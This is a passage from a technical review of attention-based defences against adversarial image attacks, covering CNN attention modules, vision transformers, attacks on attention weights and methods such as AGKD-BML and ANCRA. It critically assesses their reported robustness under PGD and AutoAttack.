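Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that this limits how steady such weights can be. The limit depends on the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread evenly and low when a few patches dominate. The lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack can shift its weights. With four patches, for example, weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) can move to (0, 1, 0, 0), a distance of 1.41. If the layer could only produce weights close to 0.25 each, an attack could barely change them.

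Training with a large learning rate made gradient-based maps steadier with almost no extra computation and no added loss term. On ResNet-50, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10. In transformers, however, the same large learning rate lets the attention weights become more concentrated, which makes them easier to shift. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by replacing the softmax with a form of attention whose weights do not have to sum to 1. Their experiments measure the stability of maps, not accuracy under attack. A transformer with the new attention also cannot reuse weights from an existing pretrained model.

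## Does weighting features by learned attention help?

An attention module is a trained part of the network that multiplies the features at each location by a weight before they reach the final layer. Unlike an attention map in the loss, it still affects classification after training ends. It is meant to make the network harder to fool by making it rely on the object, such as a cat, and mostly ignore the background. In the experiment that best isolates the module, adding it to adversarial training gained at most about two points, less than adding a simple distance penalty on the features did.

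### How an attention module works

*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Liu and JaJa, 2018) uses a typical design. Here lₙ denotes the features at location n, and g denotes a vector that summarises the whole image.

1. A small network reads lₙ together with g and gives the location a score, cₙ.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1: wₙ = e^cₙ / Σₘ e^cₘ.
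3. The module multiplies each location's features by its weight and adds up the results: h = Σₙ wₙ · lₙ.
4. The final layer computes the logits from h.

For the earlier photograph of a cat above a strip of grass, one channel responds to fur and another responds to grass.

| Position | Fur | Grass | Score | Weight | Score under attack | Weight under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.11 |
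| Top right | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.03 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.84 |

The cat logit is again twice the fur value minus twice the grass value, and the dog logit is half the grass value. Plain averaging gives a fur value of 3.5 and a grass value of 2, so the cat logit is 3 and the dog logit is 1. The learned weights raise the fur value to 6.6 and lower the grass value to 0.6, so the cat logit becomes 12.0 and the dog logit 0.3, which widens the gap between them from 2 to 11.7.

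Because the weights depend on the image, an attacker can change them too, as the last two columns show. Suppose a perturbation raises the bottom-right score from 0 to 4 and barely changes the fur and grass values. The weighted average for fur drops to 1.2, the one for grass rises to 5.0, and the logits become −7.8 for cat and 2.5 for dog. Plain averaging would have given the same answer as before, because its weights are fixed.

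### A module with a distance penalty

Liu and JaJa combined their module with adversarial training and a penalty on the distance between the clean and attacked features:

CE(x′, y) + λ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The distance is the straight-line (L2) distance, and h is the vector just before the final layer. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with each part separately and with both, at a budget of 8/255. All the attacks in the table are white-box.

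| Training | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.8% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| With the penalty | 79.5% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| With the module | 82.4% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| With both | 81.2% | 44.5% | 44.3% |

The penalty accounts for most of the robustness. The module by itself raised accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD but only 0.3 under C&W. It improved clean accuracy more consistently, by 1.6 points, while the penalty lowered it by 1.3. On a network three times as wide, the module added about 1.6 points under both attacks. On CIFAR-100, adding the module to the penalty raised accuracy under C&W by 0.1 points.

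Even these small gains may not come from the weighting. To compute g, Liu and JaJa replaced the network's average pooling with a convolutional layer between two max-pooling layers, so the version with the module also has extra trained layers. A fair control would keep those layers and fix every attention weight at the same value. The coefficient λ was also 1 for the penalty alone but 0.1 for the combination, so the combination's better clean accuracy could be partly due to the weaker penalty.

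The training attack took five steps of 2/255, too few to move a pixel across the permitted range. Increasing the attack from five steps to 200 at test time cut the baseline's accuracy from 49.9% to 38.6%. Some of the penalty's gain may therefore come from compensating for a weak training attack, and the gain might be smaller over a better baseline.

On MNIST, Liu and JaJa tested only the penalty, which raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 92.9% to 96.0%. They also compared it with adversarial logit pairing on CIFAR-10. The two methods did about equally well under PGD, but after 100 steps of C&W, accuracy was 42.9% with the feature penalty and 39.2% with logit pairing, which was slightly worse than plain adversarial training.

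They ranked the features by how far an attack moves them and found that those that moved less received larger weights, which they present as evidence that the module works as intended. This result is an average over ordinary attacked images. None of their attacks tried to change the weights, so it does not show what happens when an attacker does.

### Attention and prototypes for similar classes

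Fine-grained recognition means telling apart classes that look alike, such as species of albatross. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) examined which image regions two such classifiers used under attack. The errors came either from a part that looks similar in both species, such as the beak, or from background, such as water. The paper's defence pushes the classes' features apart only in the regions that help distinguish them.

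The network has two branches on top of shared features. The attention branch makes one map for each class and one map common to all classes, multiplies them, and averages the result to get the class scores. The other branch compares every region with ten learned prototypes per class and multiplies the similarities by the attention map, so that background counts for little. In training, a region with features x_t and attention a_t adds

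a_t · ( λ₁ · ‖x_t − p_own‖² − λ₂ · ‖x_t − p_other‖² )

where p_own is the nearest prototype of the correct class and p_other the nearest one of any other class. Despite the title's "maximal separation", the pull is much stronger than the push, since λ₁ is 10 or 100 and λ₂ is 0.08. For a beak with a squared distance of 1 from its own prototype and 4 from the nearest rival, with λ₁ = 10, the pull contributes 10 and the push only 0.32.

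With this loss alone, low-attention regions could move towards any prototype with almost no penalty. Nakka and Salzmann therefore also apply the attention maps of other images in the batch, which give some weight to the background. In practice, each class usually ended up with a single background prototype, which the attention map almost entirely removes from the prediction.

They claim that this matches or surpasses adversarial training without using any attacked images, and with almost no extra computation. The next table tests that claim for the attention branch alone, giving accuracy after ten steps of BIM, an iterated form of FGSM, at 8/255.

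| Photographs and network | Adversarial training only | New losses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, VGG-16 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-34 | 21.0% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| 196 car models, VGG-16 | 53.8% | 28.6% | 54.6% |

The claim holds in the first row and fails in the other two. On the cars, adversarial training was 25 points better than the new losses, and combining the two added less than a point. The baseline was also a low-compute form of adversarial training, with a single FGSM step from a random start. On another network, VGG-19, this baseline produced a bird classifier that scored 0% on clean images, which suggests that it needed more careful tuning.

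Nakka and Salzmann attacked the joint system by raising the cross-entropy of both branches, and then attacked the attention branch alone. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version with momentum, all with at most ten steps. They also transferred attacks from two undefended networks. On the cars, the prototype branch with VGG-16 and no adversarial training kept 32.9% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 23.4% under PGD images made on another VGG-16. The white-box attack must therefore have missed some adversarial inputs.

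The similarity function may be part of the cause. For a distance r, it is log((r² + 1)/(r² + 0.00001)), which flattens as r grows. At r = 10 its slope is about 500 times smaller than at r = 1. Once training has moved the rival prototypes far away, an attacker can learn little from the gradient about how to approach them. An adaptive attack would drop this function and move the features directly towards a rival class's prototype. Tramèr and colleagues used the same approach to break Pang and colleagues' defence, which relies on fixed class centres.

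### Removing the background

If attention helps by excluding the background, a perfect mask should show the largest possible gain. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, blacked out everything except the object before classification. They used ten classes from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, and 43 classes of German road signs, which they located with a program they wrote. The attack was ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

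| Photographs | Training | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | Ordinary | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MS-COCO | Adversarial | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| Road signs | Ordinary | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Road signs | Adversarial | 55.3% | 64.6% |

With adversarial training, the mask added 22.8 points on MS-COCO and 9.3 on the road signs. The paper's conclusion gives different figures from its results, 21.8 and 1.7. The 1.7 matches the gain in clean accuracy on the road signs, so it is probably a slip.

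We could not expect a real defence to do this well. Vaishnavi and colleagues call their result an upper bound because they took the mask as given and gave the attacker access only to the object's pixels. In practice, a program has to find the object in the attacked image, and an attacker can try to fool that program too.

The mask also leaves the attacker about 56% of the pixels on MS-COCO, which would weaken an attack even if the background were useful. It also shows the classifier the object's outline, which the attacker cannot alter. Clean accuracy with adversarial training rose by 11.4 points on MS-COCO, so the masked task was easier even without an attack. An experimenter could separate these effects by letting the attacker change only the object's pixels while the classifier sees the whole image. A smaller area to attack does not stop the attack by itself, since the ordinary network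 in the first row still failed on 97% of the images.

Two later papers also found effects in this direction, in simpler tests. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that removing the background made networks much more robust to FGSM on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, again assuming the object can be detected reliably. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) also calls its gains an upper bound and suggests that a network could use attention to do the masking itself.

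### Classifiers built from attention

A vision transformer computes three vectors for each patch of the image, called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a patch's query with every key, then applies a softmax to these scores to get the attention weights. The patch then receives the weighted sum of all the values. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

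Ordinarily trained transformers are more robust than convolutional networks only against extremely small perturbations, around 0.001, according to *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022). At the usual perturbation budgets, transformers need adversarial training too. An earlier paper, *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021), compared ordinarily trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and concluded that transformers are more robust.

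Mo and colleagues adversarially trained transformers and convolutional networks, then tested them with AutoAttack. They compared a transformer called Swin with convolutional networks of roughly similar size.

| Photographs | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet | 38.1% | 38.6% |

Neither design performs best in every case. Mo and colleagues suspect that transformers do worse on CIFAR-10 because its images are so small. Training details had a larger effect than the choice of design. A standard transformer (ViT-B) scored 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, when trained without a limit on the size of the gradient in each update. It reached 48.3% under AutoAttack when the limit was added.

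### Attacks on the attention weights

Standard attacks such as PGD can miss a weakness in a transformer's attention. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) splits the gradient of an attention head into one part that comes from changing the values and another that comes from changing the attention weights. In typical layers of trained transformers, the second part was about 20 times smaller, so PGD works almost as if the attention weights were constant.

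This is because the slope of a softmax weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w). A patch with a weight of 0.001 has a slope of only about 0.001, so an attacker has little reason to raise its score. But raising that score by 7 would give the patch more than half of the total weight.

Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the scores before the softmax. Their attacker replaces one 16 × 16 pixel square in the corner of a photograph, about 0.5% of a standard image, with any pattern. The attack, Attention-Fool, raises the cross-entropy and the average score of the square's key across other patches, giving most weight to the heads and layers where this works best. A variant raises only the score for the class token, an extra vector that gathers evidence for the final prediction.

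The tests used ordinarily trained networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 250 steps of PGD. DeiT-B is a transformer with the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe. The last column uses the class-token variant.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | With momentum and the attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
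| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The better optimiser reduced accuracy more than the attention loss did. Still, the attention loss brought ViT-B's accuracy almost to zero, and all the transformers in the study were considerably less robust than ResNet-50 to a square in the corner of the image. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a square in the centre might hurt a convolutional network more. ViT-B kept 49.8% accuracy under a black-box random search, so an attack without gradients is a poor test for this weakness.

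The effect was stronger on DETR, which finds and labels objects. In one version, a square covering less than 0.64% of the picture reduced average precision from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary loss, and to 2.1 when the attacker added the attention loss. The square did not cover the objects that the network missed.

The effect of an attention loss depends heavily on where the attacker applies it. *Patch-Fool* (2022) targets the attention weights after the softmax. With one altered patch, its attention loss lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%, but only when the attacker used cosine similarities to balance it against the cross-entropy. Adding the two losses directly left accuracy at 63.5%. In Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison, the *Patch-Fool* loss left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, and PGD on the cross-entropy alone lowered it further.

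A patch attacker can change a few pixels without limit, so these figures do not apply to attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The gradient problem could still affect Liu and JaJa's module, which also gets its weights from a softmax. PGD and C&W both backpropagate from the network's output, so an attack on the module's scores might find errors that they missed.

### Robust training that acts on attention

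Mo and colleagues proposed attention random dropping, which randomly blocks the gradient from passing through a layer's attention while the program generates the training attack. The gradient can still go around the attention, because each layer adds its attention's output to its input. The chance of blocking falls from 100% to zero during the first 5 to 20 passes through the data. Using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they compared the method with random masking, which removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches on the same schedule.

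| Transformer | Adversarial training | With attention dropping | With random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| DeiT-S | 47.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Swin-B | 46.9% | 44.4% | 47.3% |

Attention dropping helped a little on two of these networks but lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Random masking, which ignores attention, did better on eight of the ten transformers in the study. Both methods weaken the attack early in training, which probably explains the gains. The largest gain is consistent with this. With attention dropping, ConViT-S's robust accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.7%, but its clean accuracy also rose from 54.0% to 84.1%, so ordinary adversarial training had gone badly on that network.

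More recent work changes the attention formula or adds a term that shapes where attention falls. *QUEST* (2026) replaces standard attention with a form that spreads its weights more evenly over the object. On a small transformer trained with the DeiT recipe, it reports better accuracy than standard attention under FGSM, PGD, the sampling attack SPSA and AutoAttack. This fits the proof by Mehrpanah and colleagues that an attack can shift concentrated weights further than even ones. But *QUEST* changes the architecture, so its results are not evidence that a loss term helps.

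*Spec²R* (2026) uses a regulariser that makes the attention in the later layers of three transformers line up better with the objects. Its robustness test runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss over a range of perturbation budgets. Gradient masking affects that attack more than the others in AutoAttack, and the small gradients through the attention weights are another reason to test with an attack on the scores.

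For CLIP, the text-guided loss of Yu and colleagues leaves the softmax weights inside the transformer free to move. A newer method does without any attention term. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, use

CE + α · (1 − P) · KL(q_new(x′) ‖ q_orig(x)) + β · ‖f_new(x′) − f_orig(x′)‖

where P is the probability that the new model gives the correct class on the attacked image, q stands for the class probabilities and f for the image features. The factor 1 − P gives more weight to images that the attack has nearly or fully succeeded on. If P is 0.26, the factor is 0.74, and if P is 0.95, it is 0.05.

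Naghavian and Tavassolipour report that their method has higher average accuracy under AutoAttack than Yu and colleagues' method, over 15 datasets at a budget of 1/255, and uses less memory. For 100 steps of PGD and for C&W, they claim an improvement only over the older PMG-AFT. If an attention loss performs well under PGD but worse than a rival under AutoAttack, its PGD score may be partly due to a weak test. Naghavian and Tavassolipour designed the rival method and their comparison covers only one small budget, so it needs independent confirmation.

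## Do attention and distance terms help more together?

*AGKD-BML*, by Wang, Deng and colleagues, adds both an attention term and a distance term (a triplet loss) to adversarial training. The more robust of its two main versions kept 50.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 6.6 points more than plain adversarial training. But the experiments do not show how much of that gain comes from combining the terms, and some networks trained without either term do just as well.

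### The two terms

As in attention transfer, a fixed teacher trained on clean images supplies the attention map that the student has to match during adversarial training. For a clean image x and its attacked version x′, the penalty is

M(x, x′) = ‖A_T(x) − A_S(x′)‖₁

A_T and A_S are the pooled attention maps of the teacher and the student at the last convolutional layer. The L1 distance sums the absolute differences between the two maps, cell by cell. The formula does not scale the maps, but the student cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking its own map, because the teacher's map is fixed.

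Wang, Deng and colleagues found that when an attack made a network label a German shepherd as a planetarium, the map for "planetarium" changed much more than the map for "German shepherd". Steadying only the correct class's map would leave most of that change in place, so they chose a map that belongs to no particular class. In their comparison, apparently under 20 steps of PGD, the attention term gave 59.06% accuracy with Grad-CAM maps for the correct class, 58.86% with maps for the wrong class and 65.93% with pooled maps. Averaging the maps of all the classes gave slightly more, 66.55%, but took much more computation.

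The distance term extends the triplet loss of Mao and colleagues (TLA) by attacking the negative as well as the anchor. For each training image, the program finds the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the lowest loss on the clean image, and attacks the image towards it. It then picks a random clean image n from that class and attacks it back towards the first image's class, which gives n′. The total loss is

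CE + M(x, x′) + M(n, n′) + 2 · triplet(x′, x, n′) + 0.001 · (‖h(x′)‖ + ‖h(x)‖ + ‖h(n′)‖)

The positive is the clean original x, and h stands for the features. The angular distance, the margin of 0.03 and both coefficients come from TLA.

### A dog and a cat in one training step

Suppose the training image is a photograph of a dog, and the student considers "cat" the most likely wrong label.

1. The program attacks the dog towards "cat". The student now gives "dog" a probability of 40%, so the cross-entropy is 0.92 (ignoring label smoothing, which comes up below).
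2. It picks a random photograph of a cat and attacks it towards "dog".
3. The teacher's map for the clean dog is (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and the student's map for the attacked dog is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3). They differ by 0.6. If the two cat maps differ by 0.4, the attention term is 1.0.
4. Picture the features as directions in a plane, with the clean dog at 0° and the clean cat at 60°. The attacks have turned the dog to 25° and the cat to 35°. The attacked dog is 0.094 from the clean dog and 0.015 from the attacked cat, so the triplet loss is 0.094 − 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.109, which counts double.
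5. If each feature vector has a length of 10, the penalty on length is 0.03. The total is 0.92 + 1.0 + 0.22 + 0.03, or 2.17, and the program updates the student's weights to lower it.

If the clean cat had been the negative, the triplet loss in step 4 would have been zero, because the clean cat is 0.181 away from the attacked dog. Attacking the cat back therefore produces a difficult negative without searching the batch.

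When the attacks are stronger, the same push from the triplet term can move the negative in the wrong direction. Suppose the attacks turn the dog to 40° and the cat to 25°, so that the two have passed each other. Pushing the attacked cat away from the attacked dog now turns it further towards 0°, deeper among the dogs. However, real features have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves other ways to separate the two images, and the attention term also pulls the attacked cat's map back towards the clean one.

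### The version that looks best is the weaker one

Wang, Deng and colleagues trained one version with two attack steps per image and another with seven. They compared both with plain adversarial training, TLA and feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang (2019) introduced in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. Feature scattering creates training attacks without labels by disturbing the features of a whole group of images, taking into account how the images relate to one another. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

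| Training on CIFAR-10 | Attack steps in training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7 | 86.19% | 45.57% | 46.26% | 44.04% |
| One-way triplet (TLA) | 7 | 86.21% | 51.59% | 48.05% | 47.41% |
| AGKD-BML | 7 | 86.25% | 57.30% | 53.36% | 50.59% |
| Feature scattering | 1 | 90.0% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 36.64% |
| AGKD-BML | 2 | 91.99% | 71.02% | 63.67% | 37.07% |

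The 2-step version scores almost 14 points higher than the 7-step version under PGD, but 13.5 points lower under AutoAttack, where it is also seven points behind plain adversarial training. Both of its scores are upper bounds on its true robust accuracy, so the lower one is the closer estimate. For about a third of the test images, PGD failed to find an adversarial input that existed within the budget.

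A few of the figures for the other methods may mix results from different networks or settings. Their AutoAttack scores match those of Croce and Hein, whose adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so the first row seems to combine two networks. The same table in *AGKD-BML* lists TLA at 46.62% under 100 steps of PGD, which is lower than TLA's AutoAttack score, so those two numbers probably also come from different networks or settings.

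Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the variety of the attacks. AutoAttack combines four kinds, so they argue that a defence against it must generalise across kinds. They think seven attack steps produce more diverse training images than two, which makes the network more robust to AutoAttack but somewhat less robust to regular attacks such as PGD. They add that the 2-step version could still be useful where the defender knows which attack to expect.

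If variety were the reason, no single attack should do nearly as much damage as all four. Croce and Hein give the separate results for feature scattering, whose scores are very close to those of the 2-step version:

| Attack on feature scattering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted, five starts | 48.96% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, aimed at nine classes | 37.29% |
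| FAB, aimed at nine classes | 38.48% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% |

One white-box attack in AutoAttack lowers feature scattering's accuracy to 37.29%, and the other three lower it by only 0.65 points more. That attack is a form of PGD that differs from the usual one mainly in its loss and in trying every wrong class. Feature scattering is therefore vulnerable to a better-aimed attack, and AGKD-BML probably is too. The code page for *AGKD-BML* offers one trained CIFAR-10 network, so anyone could check this by running AutoAttack's four attacks on it separately.

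Defending only against a known attack is also of limited use, because an attacker who has the weights and can run PGD on the cross-entropy loss can just as easily run it on another loss.

### How label smoothing misdirects an attack

AGKD-BML and feature scattering both use label smoothing of 0.5, which may explain part of the gap. This smoothing gives the correct class only about half of the target probability and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes.

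Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Imbalanced Gradients* how label smoothing can mislead an attack. To change the label, an attack has to lower the correct logit, raise a wrong one, or both. Label smoothing trains the wrong logits to be equal, which flattens their slopes with respect to the pixels. The slope of the correct logit then dominates, and the attack follows it even where raising a wrong logit would work better. On feature scattering and three similar defences, PGD fooled the network more often when it only tried to raise the largest wrong logit than when it used the full margin loss.

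Their own attack therefore uses only one of the two logits for its first 20 steps, switching to the other logit at each new start, and uses the full margin for the remaining 80 steps. The accuracy of feature scattering was 69.35% under PGD and 42.16% under this attack. To isolate the cause, they trained the same large network with and without label smoothing.

| Training | PGD | Attack of Ma and colleagues |
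|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the PGD score of adversarial training by 5.8 points but did not make the network more robust. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concludes that smoothing adds no real robustness and makes gradient attacks stop at poor solutions, although it doubts that imbalanced gradients fully explain this.

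With label smoothing, the adversarially trained network has a gap of 6.6 points between PGD and AutoAttack. The 7-step AGKD-BML has a gap of 6.7 points, which smoothing alone could explain. The 2-step version has a much larger gap of 34 points. The weak training attack is the most likely additional cause, since the 1-step feature scattering network has the same gap, but no experiment separates the effect of the weak attack from that of smoothing.

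### Four arguments that the gradients were sound

Wang, Deng and colleagues claim that the robustness of their network does not come from obfuscated gradients, and give four reasons based on the usual checks:

- Attacks with many steps do more damage than FGSM.
- Accuracy falls steadily as the attack takes more steps or has a larger budget.
- Images made on an undefended network fool the classifier less often than white-box attacks do.
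- An attack that uses no gradients leaves 88.67% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD leave 71.02%.

Their measurements support each statement. But feature scattering shows the same pattern on the checks they ran on both networks, and its robust accuracy is at most 36.64%.

| Attack | AGKD-BML, 2 steps | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.69% | 78.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 71.02% | 70.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 70.72% | 68.6% |
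| PGD images from an undefended network | 90.75% | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 37.07% | 36.64% |

The result without gradients reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the network. The attack left accuracy only 3.3 points below the clean score, but AutoAttack showed that more than half of all test images were still correctly classified after it and could be fooled. Against feature scattering, the stronger Square Attack, which also uses no gradients, left 59.12% accuracy, while the white-box Auto-PGD left 64.42% when it attacked the cross-entropy. A white-box attack doing worse than one without gradients is the warning sign in the fourth check. The check therefore needs a strong attack of each kind.

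The claim may be right in a narrow sense, because the gradients have not vanished and a different loss can use them. Ma and colleagues point out that the standard checks for obfuscated gradients do not detect imbalanced gradients. Passing the checks therefore does not support the figure of 71%.

The results on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet also come from PGD and C&W attacks, and there are no AutoAttack figures for either dataset. On SVHN, AGKD-BML kept 74.94% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy under C&W fell from 69.85% at 20 steps to 62.22% at 100, so the shorter attack had stopped too early. On Tiny ImageNet, with a smaller network, it kept 21.78% under PGD and 18.03% under C&W, compared with 19.59% and 16.92% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was almost 11 points higher.

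### What the ablation can establish

Wang, Deng and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They trained networks with the attention term alone, the two-way triplet alone and both.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.42% | 45.57% | 46.26% |
| One-way triplet (TLA) | 58.88% | 51.59% | 48.05% |
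| Two-way triplet | 71.08% | 60.51% | 56.53% |
| Attention term | 75.57% | 65.93% | 60.71% |
| Both | 76.69% | 71.02% | 63.67% |

The last three rows, all from the 2-step version, can be compared with one another. Under all three attacks, the attention term alone did better than the triplet alone, and using both did better than either. Under PGD, the attention term alone is 20.4 points above adversarial training and the triplet alone is 14.9 points above it. These gains sum to 35.3 points, but the combination is only 25.5 points ahead, so the gains overlap.

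It is less clear whether these gains are real robustness. The full 2-step version scored 34 points lower when Wang, Deng and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack. The five points that the triplet term adds to the attention term under PGD could therefore be real robustness, or the triplet term could just make PGD even less effective at finding adversarial inputs. The C&W result doesn't settle this, because the full method scored 63.67% under that attack, which is also far above its AutoAttack score.

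The table also lacks a network trained with two attack steps and label smoothing but without the attention and distance terms. The nearest substitute is in the supplement to *AGKD-BML*, where feature scattering, retrained with two attack steps, scored 70.51% under PGD. It uses no attention map or triplet loss, yet it comes within about half a point of the full method. Most of the apparent gain over adversarial training may therefore come from the training recipe that feature scattering and the full method share.

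Likewise, the two-way triplet's nine-point lead over the one-way triplet is not evidence that attacking the negative back helps, because the one-way network trained with seven attack steps and the two-way network with two. A convincing ablation would train four networks with the seven-step recipe, using neither term, each term alone, and both, and test them all with AutoAttack.

### What else changed

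The 7-step version is a better basis for judging the method, because its lead survives AutoAttack. It is 6.6 points ahead of adversarial training and 3.2 ahead of TLA, at practically the same clean accuracy. But the networks in that comparison differ in more than their loss terms:

- **Training attack.** AGKD-BML aims its attacks at the most confusing class, while plain adversarial training accepts any wrong class.
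- **Labels.** AGKD-BML uses label smoothing of 0.5. This can raise its PGD score, but judging by the experiment of Ma and colleagues, it should not raise its AutoAttack score.
- **Stopping time.** The 7-step version stopped after 155 passes through the data, five passes after a cut in the learning rate. The adversarial training in the paper's timing comparison ran for 200 passes, and TLA for 55.
- **Classification loss.** The supplement states that the versions trained with many attack steps use the MART loss, which puts more weight on misclassified images. This probably includes the 7-step version.

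The choice of when training stops and the MART loss could each explain much of the lead. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an adversarially trained network that stopped early kept 52.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a MART network kept 50.94%. The 7-step AGKD-BML kept 50.59%. All three are WideResNets, but only AGKD-BML uses an attention map or a triplet loss.

Using more attack steps or a deeper network did not change this much. Versions of AGKD-BML trained with ten steps kept about 50.8% on the same network and between 51.05% and 51.63% on a deeper one. The benefit may lie partly in clean accuracy, which is 86.25% for the 7-step version, 85.52% for the early-stopped network and 83.62% for MART. Different groups trained these networks, so differences of a point or less are not reliable.

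The method also requires more computation, because every training image needs two attacks and two passes through the teacher. The two-step version took 29.3 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 27.9 hours for plain adversarial training with seven steps.

### A later combination

Researchers have continued to use both ideas. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) includes an attention map from a teacher trained on clean data among the alternatives to its own method, with the maps scaled to length 1. ANCRA is more similar to AGKD-BML. In *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add it to existing methods such as TRADES.

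ANCRA also perturbs an image from another class towards the training image's class. If the network gives both images the same label, the loss includes a penalty that depends on p and p₀, the probabilities the network assigns to that label for the training image and the perturbed image. With the setting Zhou and colleagues chose, the penalty is √(p · p₀), and training treats p as a constant. If a clean dog has p = 0.81 and a cat perturbed towards "dog" has p₀ = 0.64, the penalty is 0.72. Training can reduce it only by lowering the probability of "dog" for the perturbed cat, which is close to ordinary adversarial training on the cat.

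The attention part, called reverse attention, multiplies each feature by the final layer's weight for one class, then passes the result through the final layer again. This class is the correct one during training and the network's first prediction at test time. Reverse attention uses no attention map or teacher network.

A small example shows why this can mislead an attack. Suppose the features are f₁ = 1.1 and f₂ = 1.0, and the final layer's weights are (2, −1) for cat and (−1, 2) for dog. The first logits are then 1.2 for cat and 0.9 for dog. Multiplying the features by the cat weights gives (2.2, −1.0), and the new logits are 5.4 and −4.2. The gap grows from 0.3 to 9.6, but a tiny change in the features that reverses the first prediction still reverses the final one.

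The gradient also points the wrong way. The first gap is 3f₁ − 3f₂, so an attacker should lower f₁ and raise f₂. The final gap is 6f₁ + 3f₂, so PGD tries to lower both.

The published scores fit this explanation. On a ResNet-18, adding ANCRA to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.44% to 59.70%. Adding it to plain adversarial training gave 85.10% accuracy on clean images and 89.03% under PGD. The PGD attack was not working, since accuracy was higher under it than on clean images.

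Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran adaptive attacks that included the first prediction in the loss. Accuracy under PGD fell from 82.96% to 61.68% for the network trained with TRADES and ANCRA. They ran the adaptive form of AutoAttack only on two larger networks:

| Network | TRADES, standard AutoAttack | TRADES with ANCRA, adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 51.11% | 51.85% |
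| WideResNet-34-10 | 50.79% | 51.99% |

The gain was 14 points on the small network but only 0.7 and 1.2 points here. The paper reports that its main results vary by up to 1.3 points, so gains this small could be due to chance. The 59.70% on the ResNet-18 is also probably too high, since a smaller network is not normally more robust than a larger one trained the same way.

The baseline on the small network was also weak. When Zhou and colleagues trained TRADES with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, its best accuracy under PGD was 52.17%, up from 48.40% in the main comparison.

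Their test of the separate parts, apparently run under the adaptive attacks, gives little sign that reverse attention and the contrast term work better together. Reverse attention alone scored 61.59% under PGD. Adding the contrast term raised this to 61.68% and raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy under C&W was 72.36%, far above the PGD score, so even the adaptive version of C&W was weak against reverse attention.

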